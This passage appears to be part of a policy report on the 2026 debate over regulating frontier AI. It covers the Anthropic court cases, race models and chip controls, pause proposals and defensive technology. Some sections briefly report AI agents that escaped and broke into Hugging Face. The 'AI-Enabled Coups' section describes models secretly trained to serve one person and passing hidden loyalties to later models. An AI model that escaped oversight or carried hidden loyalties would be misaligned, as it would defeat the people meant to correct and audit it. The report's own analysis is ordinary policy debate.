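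The more useful version of the criticism concerns predictability. A statute would normally say which models it covers, how long a review may take and where a developer can appeal. People who fought such laws, and who welcomed the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws, instead got decisions that officials could make in private and change the next week.

Opponents of legislation can reply that a president can revoke an order in a day, while a bad statute may last for decades, and that Hegseth used statutes against Anthropic that Congress had passed for other purposes. In the 2024 conversation that Masnick quotes, Horowitz said that government should regulate AI "when things start happening that do need regulation". By June 2026 the best models could find and exploit serious security holes, so some intervention was consistent with what he had said. These are good arguments against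 broad or premature laws, but they are weaker against a narrow one, because having no such law didn't stop the government from switching off a model.

### Why Ball wants a small law before a large one

Dean Ball shares most of the premises of Andreessen's side of the debate but draws the opposite lesson. His *2023*, an essay on his views of AI, calls techno-optimism a duty to past and future generations. In Hyperdimensional he opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, rules against misinformation, most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI, and all pauses and bans. He is sceptical that AI will kill everyone or destroy human work. He would also repeal much of the existing law that hinders robots and self-driving cars.

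His exception is catastrophic risk, meaning extreme damage that people do by misusing AI, for instance to attack hospitals or power plants. No company could pay for such damage, and he gives three more reasons for a state role. Mass death is bad, defending people from it is a basic purpose of the state, and the state will get involved anyway because no security agency will ignore a commercial product that works as a weapon.

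The last reason explains the rest of Ball's strategy. He fears that once the security agencies understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves and whoever they favour, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He thinks libertarians who deny the risks will gain only a little time. He thinks they should instead help write rules that give the state a useful but limited job and place private bodies between it and the laboratories. He borrows Cowen's phrase for this, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

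Sceptics can object that agencies with one power usually ask for another, so a small law may lead to broader ones. Ball has to assume that a limited role satisfies officials, or at least restrains them. Court rulings in 2026 mildly support him, because narrow wording did restrain officials. The California court could protect Anthropic partly because Congress had written "adversary" into the law, while the Washington court had more room to side with the government because another law used the broader term "any person".

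His definition of catastrophe seems too narrow, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not carrying out anyone's plan to attack it, so a law limited to human misuse might not have covered them. Extending the law to such accidents would give the state access to what companies do inside their laboratories, and that access would be harder to limit than a rule about weapons.

### Training AI to refuse

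Libertarians who trust neither the state nor the companies want protections built into the technology. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* opposes both slowing AI through regulation and giving the government control of it. It argues that developers should train their models to respect liberty, so that an AI refuses if an official orders it to spy on citizens. The idea comes from the "cypherpunks", programmers who promoted encryption because they didn't expect governments to keep promises about privacy. In the article, Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, tells developers to build systems that have no "head that the state can point a gun at".

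A model that could refuse orders would restore a check that is lost when simple programs replace secret policemen, who can refuse out of conscience. But this check is less dependable than encryption, which rests on mathematics that no government can change. A model's values come from training, which developers can't yet do reliably and which anyone with the model's files can partly undo. A government could also train its own model. And someone has to decide what respecting liberty means when, for example, the police have a valid warrant.

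The Washington ruling creates another problem for this plan, which is meant to manage without law but may need legal protection. According to Mondaq, the majority thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company couldn't alter the model afterwards. On that reasoning, a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance might be grounds for excluding its maker.

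### Coups without soldiers

Safety advocates reply that tyranny could also come from outside the state. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a handful of people might be able to seize power on their own.

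- A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey him personally. A president could do this with military robots and then ignore an election.
- Somebody at an AI company trains a model to serve him secretly. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, including those that the company sells to the army.
- A small group has sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and uses them before others catch up.

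A libertarian can fairly answer that a company has no army or prisons and has to compete for customers, so a president remains the more likely tyrant. But both protections weaken if one company gets far ahead and the army runs on its models. This also partly supports the department's general worry about hidden behaviour in AI, although the department had no evidence of any in Claude. The report argues about systems that don't yet exist and can't establish how likely such a coup is. It does show that "state or market" is the wrong way to frame the choice, since the danger in all three cases is that very few people command the best AI and nobody else can check what it has been trained to do.

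Their remedies include some that libertarians should like. They want governments to require that military AI obey the law rather than an individual, and to buy it from several suppliers. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, which is close to Reason's proposal. Their other recommendations include outside audits to look for secret loyalties, and access to the most powerful systems for several independent parties. A government that stayed out of AI would have no way to ensure that the audits happened or that access was shared.

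### Limits both camps could accept

Independent courts have the widest support. In California, the free-market Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic. For the Washington case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from Ball, the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate. It lists one outside brief for the department, by Thayer. Courts are slow, however. Anthropic filed its Washington case on 9 March, and the judges refused in April to suspend the designation and did not rule until late September. A start-up that depended on government work could have gone bankrupt by then.

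Narrow statutes would give judges more to enforce. A law could cover only models that exceed a published danger threshold, keep the exact tests secret, and let a developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. It could also limit what the state does with AI. If Congress banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, their protection would no longer depend on a company's terms of service, and the army could not complain that unelected executives had made the decision.

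Both camps also have reason to divide oversight among several institutions. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A civilian body could run the tests instead, a judge could approve any order to stop a model, and Congress could receive the results. This would slow the response to an emergency, so the law might allow a model to be stopped for a few days before a judge reviews the order.

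The two camps would still disagree about what to do if these limits weren't enough. A government with divided and reviewable powers can regulate a few companies with enormous data centres, but it could not stop thousands of people from making Bostrom's "easy nukes" at home. A government facing that danger would have to choose between the surveillance Caplan fears and the losses Bostrom describes.

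## Would slowing down at home hand AI to rivals abroad?

An American law binds only the developers within its reach, so opponents of AI regulation argue that slowing them down would let China take the lead, leaving the world no safer and the United States weaker. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS News in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Thierer also doubts that enough nations would agree to a pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's version of the argument, "whoever wins AI wins".

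The argument needs four premises:

1. Foreign rivals are close enough behind to overtake.
2. They will not slow down if the United States does.
3. Coming second would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying.
4. The rules in question would cost enough time to lose the lead.

The third premise involves a trade-off. Suppose that slowing down raises China's chance of building the decisive AI first by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 points. Slowing down is then a mistake only if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the disaster. People may well think it would be if the disaster they have in mind is a large cyberattack, but probably won't if it is extinction.

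### How competitors trade safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small model of such a race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Each team has a random ability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e; if not, every team gets 0. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a losing team gets 0, as it would in a disaster.

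Suppose that the teams know each other's abilities and that the best is ahead of the second best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e). It will accept second place as long as losing is worth at least as much, so the leader can afford safety of up to

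s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's AI is safe only a quarter of the time. Doubling the lead would raise that to half, and so would halving the enmity.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, from solving the model for each case.

| | Teams know nobody's ability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
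|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team has more rivals to beat and the top two are usually closer in ability. Armstrong and his colleagues also concluded that the danger increases when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak takes less care to try to catch up, which pushes stronger teams to take less care too. But when enmity is mild, it is safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can take more care.

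The model helps both sides. It supports Sacks's wish for a large lead, but only if the leader uses that lead to improve safety. The teams in it also can't sign an agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two competitors choose whether to pause. For some values of the model's parameters, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, and for others the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the second case, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut. The larger the winner's prize, the fewer the cases in which any agreement makes sense.

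### Is there a race to win?

In "Most Technologies Aren't Races" (2023), Scott Alexander argued that countries that were late to adopt cars or electricity could copy the technology, and that the first country to adopt it gained no lasting power over them. He allowed that AI might be different if it suddenly began to improve itself, so that a lead of a few months became permanent. But anyone who expects that should worry most about whether the winner can control what it has built. People who insist on racing but dismiss that danger have to assume that AI will be powerful enough to give one country lasting power over others, yet easy to control.

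In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the assumption that restraint is hopeless. She lists the usual objections, including that slowing down would only postpone death by a few years and that fast progress might be safer. She answers that countries have often left valuable technologies alone. Hardly any have pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without anything like a world government to forbid them. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies in 2018, China imprisoned him. Grace also argues that if the first advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, a country gains nothing by building it before its rivals.

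These precedents show that competition doesn't always force everyone to build whatever is possible, but none involved a technology with the profits or military value of AI. Biological weapons are a less reassuring precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty provided no inspectors who could have found it.

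Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of. A slightly better model doesn't give a country military dominance without factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees little reason to assume that the American government would still control it. Alexander raised the same objection, and neither Trump's slogan nor Sacks's warning addresses it.

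### What a seven-month lead can buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about three months behind the best models of any kind. The averages depend on which models and dates a researcher compares, and both estimates predate the rapid progress of summer 2026. They still support the first premise, since a gap of months is small enough to close.

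If China trails by seven months and keeps going at full speed, a United States working at half speed loses its lead after 14 months. By then it has made seven months' worth of progress instead of 14, so it has delayed its own most dangerous models by seven months. Whatever speed the United States chooses, slowing down alone can delay those models by no more than the length of its lead before China catches up. Dario Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is longer than a seven-month lead allows.

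That calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for instance through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If China slowed to three-quarters speed when the United States slowed to half, the lead would last 28 months and allow a delay of 14 months.

Many domestic rules would delay developers much less than a pause would. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Three waits of 90 days would use up a seven-month lead if the developer could do nothing useful while waiting, but a duty to report incidents would use up hardly any of it. The fourth premise therefore supports objections to long delays, but not to most of the safety rules that legislators have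 passed.

Domestic rivalry also causes some of the hurry. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the most pivotal race is between OpenAI and Anthropic. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could loosen its safeguards if a rival launched a dangerous system without comparable ones. A rule that held both companies to the same standard would remove that pressure, and America could give up a few weeks of its lead this way without falling behind China.

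### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI research later, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

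An essay on the economics blog Noahpinion identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it is a good response. Someone who doubts all three can still favour some of the preparation for a slowdown, because tools for checking an agreement take years to develop and cost little compared with the slowdown itself.

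Amodei went further in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so they could now use the time. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
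- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government's help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei thinks a global pause is unlikely. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This fits the race model's formula, in which a longer lead allows more safety. But the formula also includes enmity, which may grow under a plan to hold China back while asking for its cooperation.

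In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei thus accepts much of the foreign-rival argument and differs from Sacks mainly over how much of the American lead to give up. Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland's reasoning about time is stronger than Amodei's if safety needs many years, but his pause would give up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would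 reciprocate.

### Why Trump and Sacks refused

Trump rejected a significant slowdown, arguing that the United States must not give up its lead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Yaël Ossowski, writing in Townhall, praised the refusal for a different reason, calling it a victory for open competition.

Sacks, who had left the job of White House AI czar in March, told OpenAI and Anthropic in a post to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces the post, which also said China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". He gave his warning to CBS the next day. The statements don't strictly conflict, because pausing all development is a bigger step than two companies holding back a few models. But by Sacks's own account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the American lead, and China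 would gain as much from a voluntary delay as from a compulsory one of the same length. His real objection must therefore be to the regulator, and the point about China adds little to it.

The writer Venkatesh Rao starts from the accelerationists' goal but reaches the opposite policy. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), he adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The idea is that people who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save. OpenAI's stoppages after its agents escaped are a small example, and the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island is a large one. If an accident would halt work for a year, a six-week delay saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of that accident by at least about 12 percentage points. A smaller reduction would justify the delay only to someone who values safety for its own sake.

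### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Whether China would slow down is harder to judge than Sacks suggests, because nobody with the power to make it an offer has done so. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. That was a reasonable reading, since the plan included tighter limits on chips, but it is little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal that bound both sides equally. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state so quick to suppress other harms isn't already slowing AI research. Its leaders may think the danger is small, or that it is too risky to stop while they are behind.

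In September the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Before the presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

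According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency said Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Neither the agreement nor Xi's call limits how fast either country develops AI. They weaken the claim that China won't cooperate on AI safety at all, but not the claim that it won't slow down.

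### Chip controls as a test of consistency

Export controls on AI chips are among the strongest forms of state intervention in technology. An American company needs a licence before it can sell certain chips to a willing Chinese buyer, and officials decide case by case. A libertarian who opposes prior approval on principle should dislike these controls, but someone who opposes safety rules because they think losing to China would be a disaster should strongly support them, unless they believe the controls backfire.

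Opponents of AI regulation have split over selling chips to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, led the chamber when it passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, and in November 2026 he supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Sacks defended some chip sales in 2025 because he thought Chinese developers who couldn't buy American chips would buy Huawei's, and so help Huawei improve. His argument is serious, but the more easily China can replace American chips, the less selling them protects the lead that Sacks cites as a reason not to slow down.

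The administration's record is hard to reconcile with its warnings. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations, the usual threshold in American safety laws, in just over three days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

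The dispute also gives libertarians some evidence for their usual complaints about licensing. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it had, an office that can grant or refuse billions of dollars in sales will attract lobbying, whether its purpose is national security or public safety.

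Chip controls pose a problem for supporters of a slowdown. They lengthen the lead that a careful country could use to work on safety, but they also give the country behind another reason to hurry. In the race model, doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's AI exactly as dangerous as before.

### What inspectors would have to find out

A mutual slowdown would be credible only if each country could detect cheating before it mattered. Suppose both agree to work at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors catch the cheater after four months, it will have gained two months of progress, which the other country can probably recover. If they catch it after two years, it will have gained a year, which is more than the whole American lead.

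Past treaties banned what the parties could detect. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests alone because outsiders couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares his proposed limit on AI that improves AI to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped missile launchers that satellites could count. Satellites can't measure how fast AI improves itself, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

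A first agreement would probably have to limit chips. Inspectors would need to know where almost all advanced chips are, which is feasible because few factories can make them and large clusters use enormous amounts of electricity. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, and equipment built to enforce export controls could help enforce a treaty. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use inside the declared data centres. Even that might not be enough, since a developer who finds a more efficient method can make faster progress with the same chips. Detecting this would require people inside the companies, like Amodei's embedded evaluators, but Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had invited in.

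The inspectors would also have to show each government that the other was keeping to the limit, without revealing how close the other was to winning. In the race model, two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's ability have a 50 percent chance of disaster, which rises to 67 percent once they learn how strong they are.

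## Which technologies should government speed up?

Chip controls and treaties slow somebody down. Governments also influence which technologies arrive first by paying for research, promising to buy new products and deciding who may build. Many techno-optimists want governments to do more of this, so believing in progress doesn't have to mean wanting a small state.

### Libertarians and liberals who want to build

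Cowen wants a stronger government than most libertarians do. In Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), he argues that old-style libertarianism can't deal with problems like climate change, and that its smarter followers have moved towards what he calls state capacity libertarianism. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, which is different from its size. Cowen thinks Denmark should have a smaller government, but counts it among the freer and more secure countries. He blames excessive regulation for many American failures and incapable government for many others, including traffic jams and decaying infrastructure.

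Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, had noticed the same shift in his own views. Other libertarians were less persuaded. Econlib's *State Capacity versus Libertarianism* criticises Cowen for making eleven assertions with hardly any argument, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II* answers his proposal with a qualified "no". A post in the Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* objects that skilful management by experts has no constituency. Stigler's theory supports this objection, since an industry that wants favours will lobby a capable agency too. But few voters demand a minimal state either, so the objection is no reason to prefer the older programme.

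The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson reached a similar position from the left in *Abundance* (2025). They argue that American liberals subsidise things people need, such as homes, while supporting rules that block their construction. Many of those rules date from the 1970s, when campaigners wanted to stop motorways and pollution, and opponents of railways and solar farms now use them too. In 2008 Californians voted to borrow money for a high-speed rail line that was supposed to open in 2020 and has still not opened. Klein also criticises officials for adding unrelated goals to each project, for example by asking companies that applied for microchip subsidies about childcare.

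The progress studies writers are a looser group. In 2019, Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field to study why some places and institutions produce more inventions than others. During the pandemic they helped run Fast Grants, which aimed to decide on research grant applications within 48 hours. In a survey of recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant. Gratitude may have influenced their answers, but researchers studying a new virus plainly should not have had to wait months for money.

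| | Build or run | Pay for | Stop blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Better infrastructure, immigration courts that work | Science, nuclear power, space programmes | Markets, much more immigration |
| Klein and Thompson | Railways, power lines, public housing | Riskier research, promises to buy new inventions | Homes and clean energy held up by zoning and environmental reviews |
| Progress studies writers | New kinds of research institute | Quick grants, experiments in how to fund science | Skilled immigration, nuclear power, faster drug trials |

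### Who paid for the iPhone?

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato gives governments much more credit for past inventions than libertarians do. The US military paid for GPS and for the network that became the internet. The Pentagon's research agency funded the project that led to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. Mazzucato admires what Apple made from such technologies, but says taxpayers took the earliest and largest risks and deserve a share of the profits. Around 2009 the US government backed loans of $535 million to the solar company Solyndra and $465 million to the carmaker Tesla. Taxpayers lost most of the Solyndra money when the company went bankrupt, but Tesla's success earned them only the repayment of its loan with interest.

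The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi answered in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that paying for a component is different from inventing the product. The officials who funded GPS wanted to guide weapons and had no plans for a phone. They add that modern governments spend so much that a historian can find public money in the history of almost any product, and that the early Industrial Revolution happened with very little public money.

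McCloskey and Mingardi are right that a list of ingredients doesn't show what would have happened without the state. Mazzucato's supporters can reply that companies neglect basic research because their competitors can use the results, and Nordhaus's figure for inventors' small share of the gains supports them. Better evidence comes from studies of who happened to get public money. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues (2019) used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health ranks applications. These quirks gave some areas of research more money than equally promising ones. Every extra $10 million led private companies to obtain between two and three more patents.

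Sabrina Howell (2017) compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a government grant with others that narrowly missed one. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, but later grants of about $1 million had no clear benefit. This is good evidence for public funding of research and first prototypes, which private investors find hard to judge, but much weaker evidence for officials investing in companies that already have a product.

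### How Operation Warp Speed moved the risk

Suppose the first doses of a vaccine cost $1 billion to make and the vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working. A company that starts production before the trial ends would waste $700 million on average. It would gain only a few months of extra sales, so it waits. Those months may be worth far more than $700 million to everybody else.

In May 2020 the Trump administration set up Operation Warp Speed to remove this reason for waiting. It paid some companies to develop vaccines and make doses early, and promised to buy the doses. Pfizer accepted only the promise to buy, and would be paid only once regulators had authorised its vaccine, so its shareholders still bore the cost of failure. Moderna, a much smaller company, also took development money. The table shows the first large commitments.

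| Vaccine maker | Commitment | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | about $2.5 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | about $1.5 billion | Authorised in February 2021, restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised in July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
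| Sanofi and GSK | up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, but administering them went less well. Officials had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020. Fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then, partly because the states had little money for giving the shots.

The programme cost around $18 billion in 2020. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, so the programme had to save 72,000 years of life to break even. If a typical Covid death took away ten years of life, that meant preventing about 7,200 deaths, fewer than the disease caused in three days that January. The programme would therefore have been worth the money even if the companies could have delivered the same vaccines on their own a few weeks later.

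Purchase commitments worked here because officials could describe what they wanted and a trial could show whether they had got it. A government could use the same method to get a better air filter. It would have more trouble buying a reliable way to control AI agents, because engineers have no agreed test for one. The programme was also not entirely voluntary, which matters to libertarians. The government used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders ahead of other customers'.

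### Speeding up defence

Andreessen's manifesto offers little help in choosing what to build first. Vitalik Buterin supplied an answer in a 10,000-word essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to the manifesto. His defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, covers four areas:

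- Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which can keep a town running when the grid fails.
- Biological defence includes vaccines, air filters and tests that find a new virus in sewage.
- Cyber defence includes secure software and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- Information defence includes prediction markets and Community Notes, a system through which users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts.

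Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already reduced the spread of the virus, and 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket sensor detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and that filters halve this to 1.5. The outbreak then shrinks if these precautions prevent more than 56 percent of the infections that a person taking them would otherwise pass on, because 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.56) is just under 1. None of these defences has to be perfect, and they work whether the virus came from bats or was released by terrorists.

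Bostrom suggested something similar in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". He thought that people would eventually invent most things that are possible, so they should try to influence the order by delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin adds the requirement about central power. He rejects Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an example of seeking safety through control, and points out that authorities can be a source of danger too. In his 2023 essay, Buterin says much less than Bostrom about delaying technologies.

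Both proposals are hard to apply because many technologies serve attack as well as defence. A program that finds security holes can help attackers or defenders, and research on dangerous viruses may produce a vaccine or start an outbreak. Buterin himself says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Public money should go first to technologies that are hard to use for harm, such as air filters. For the rest, officials would have to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more, which depends on who gets the technology first and whether defenders can act on what they learn. Investors are making some of these judgements too. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, has created a programme for defensive technology.

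### What if there isn't time?

The criticism Buterin took most seriously came from safety advocates, who told him that his plan might work if powerful AI were 50 years away, but not if it were three years away. With so little time, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and somebody would have to slow the dangerous ones. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of fatal acceleration, in which protection can't be sped up.

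In reply, Buterin first proposes liability for users, who decide what an AI does, and for the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of computers pay if an AI takes over their machines and uses them in a catastrophe. This would give everybody a reason to fix weak security, but it runs into Shavell's problem of the defendant who can't pay. A small hospital that couldn't have prevented an attack would owe the victims more than it could pay.

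If liability were too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a device that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties, approve every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so a government couldn't switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

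This is a more modest power than permanent licensing, but any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. Chips already in use would lack the device. If better methods made each computing operation three times as useful every year, they would cancel out a 90 percent cut in about two years. The pause would therefore delay AI progress for about as long as Buterin asks, but not much longer.

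### Making society harder to hurt

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, would rely on defences even for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose inventions such as electricity, which changed the economy slowly because companies had to reorganise their work to use them. They want governments to make society resilient by preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning licences, bans on open-weight models and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

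Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether it is helping with a crime. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or from a thief who wants someone's password. A model that refused such requests to avoid helping the thief would also frustrate the marketers. Email filters and browser warnings protect the victim whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions make society fragile, because safety then depends on a few companies never losing control of their models.

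The name "AI as Normal Technology" has misled some readers. In their newsletter of that name, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they are making a weak claim, that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They don't oppose regulation in principle. They want developers to disclose more about high-stakes systems and to report failures, and Jotwell points out that their argument leaves room for laws on deepfakes and other present harms. They admit that some of their policies, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously, though caution is of limited use once a model's weights are public.

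People can support the policy without accepting its premise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is so unlike earlier inventions that slowing defensive work would be especially dangerous while adversaries improve their attacks.

### Hospitals, viruses and escaped agents

Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*, praised the 2025 paper in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law.

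Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years. These programs helped attackers, but they helped defenders more, because defenders know their own systems and can repair them. The two concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

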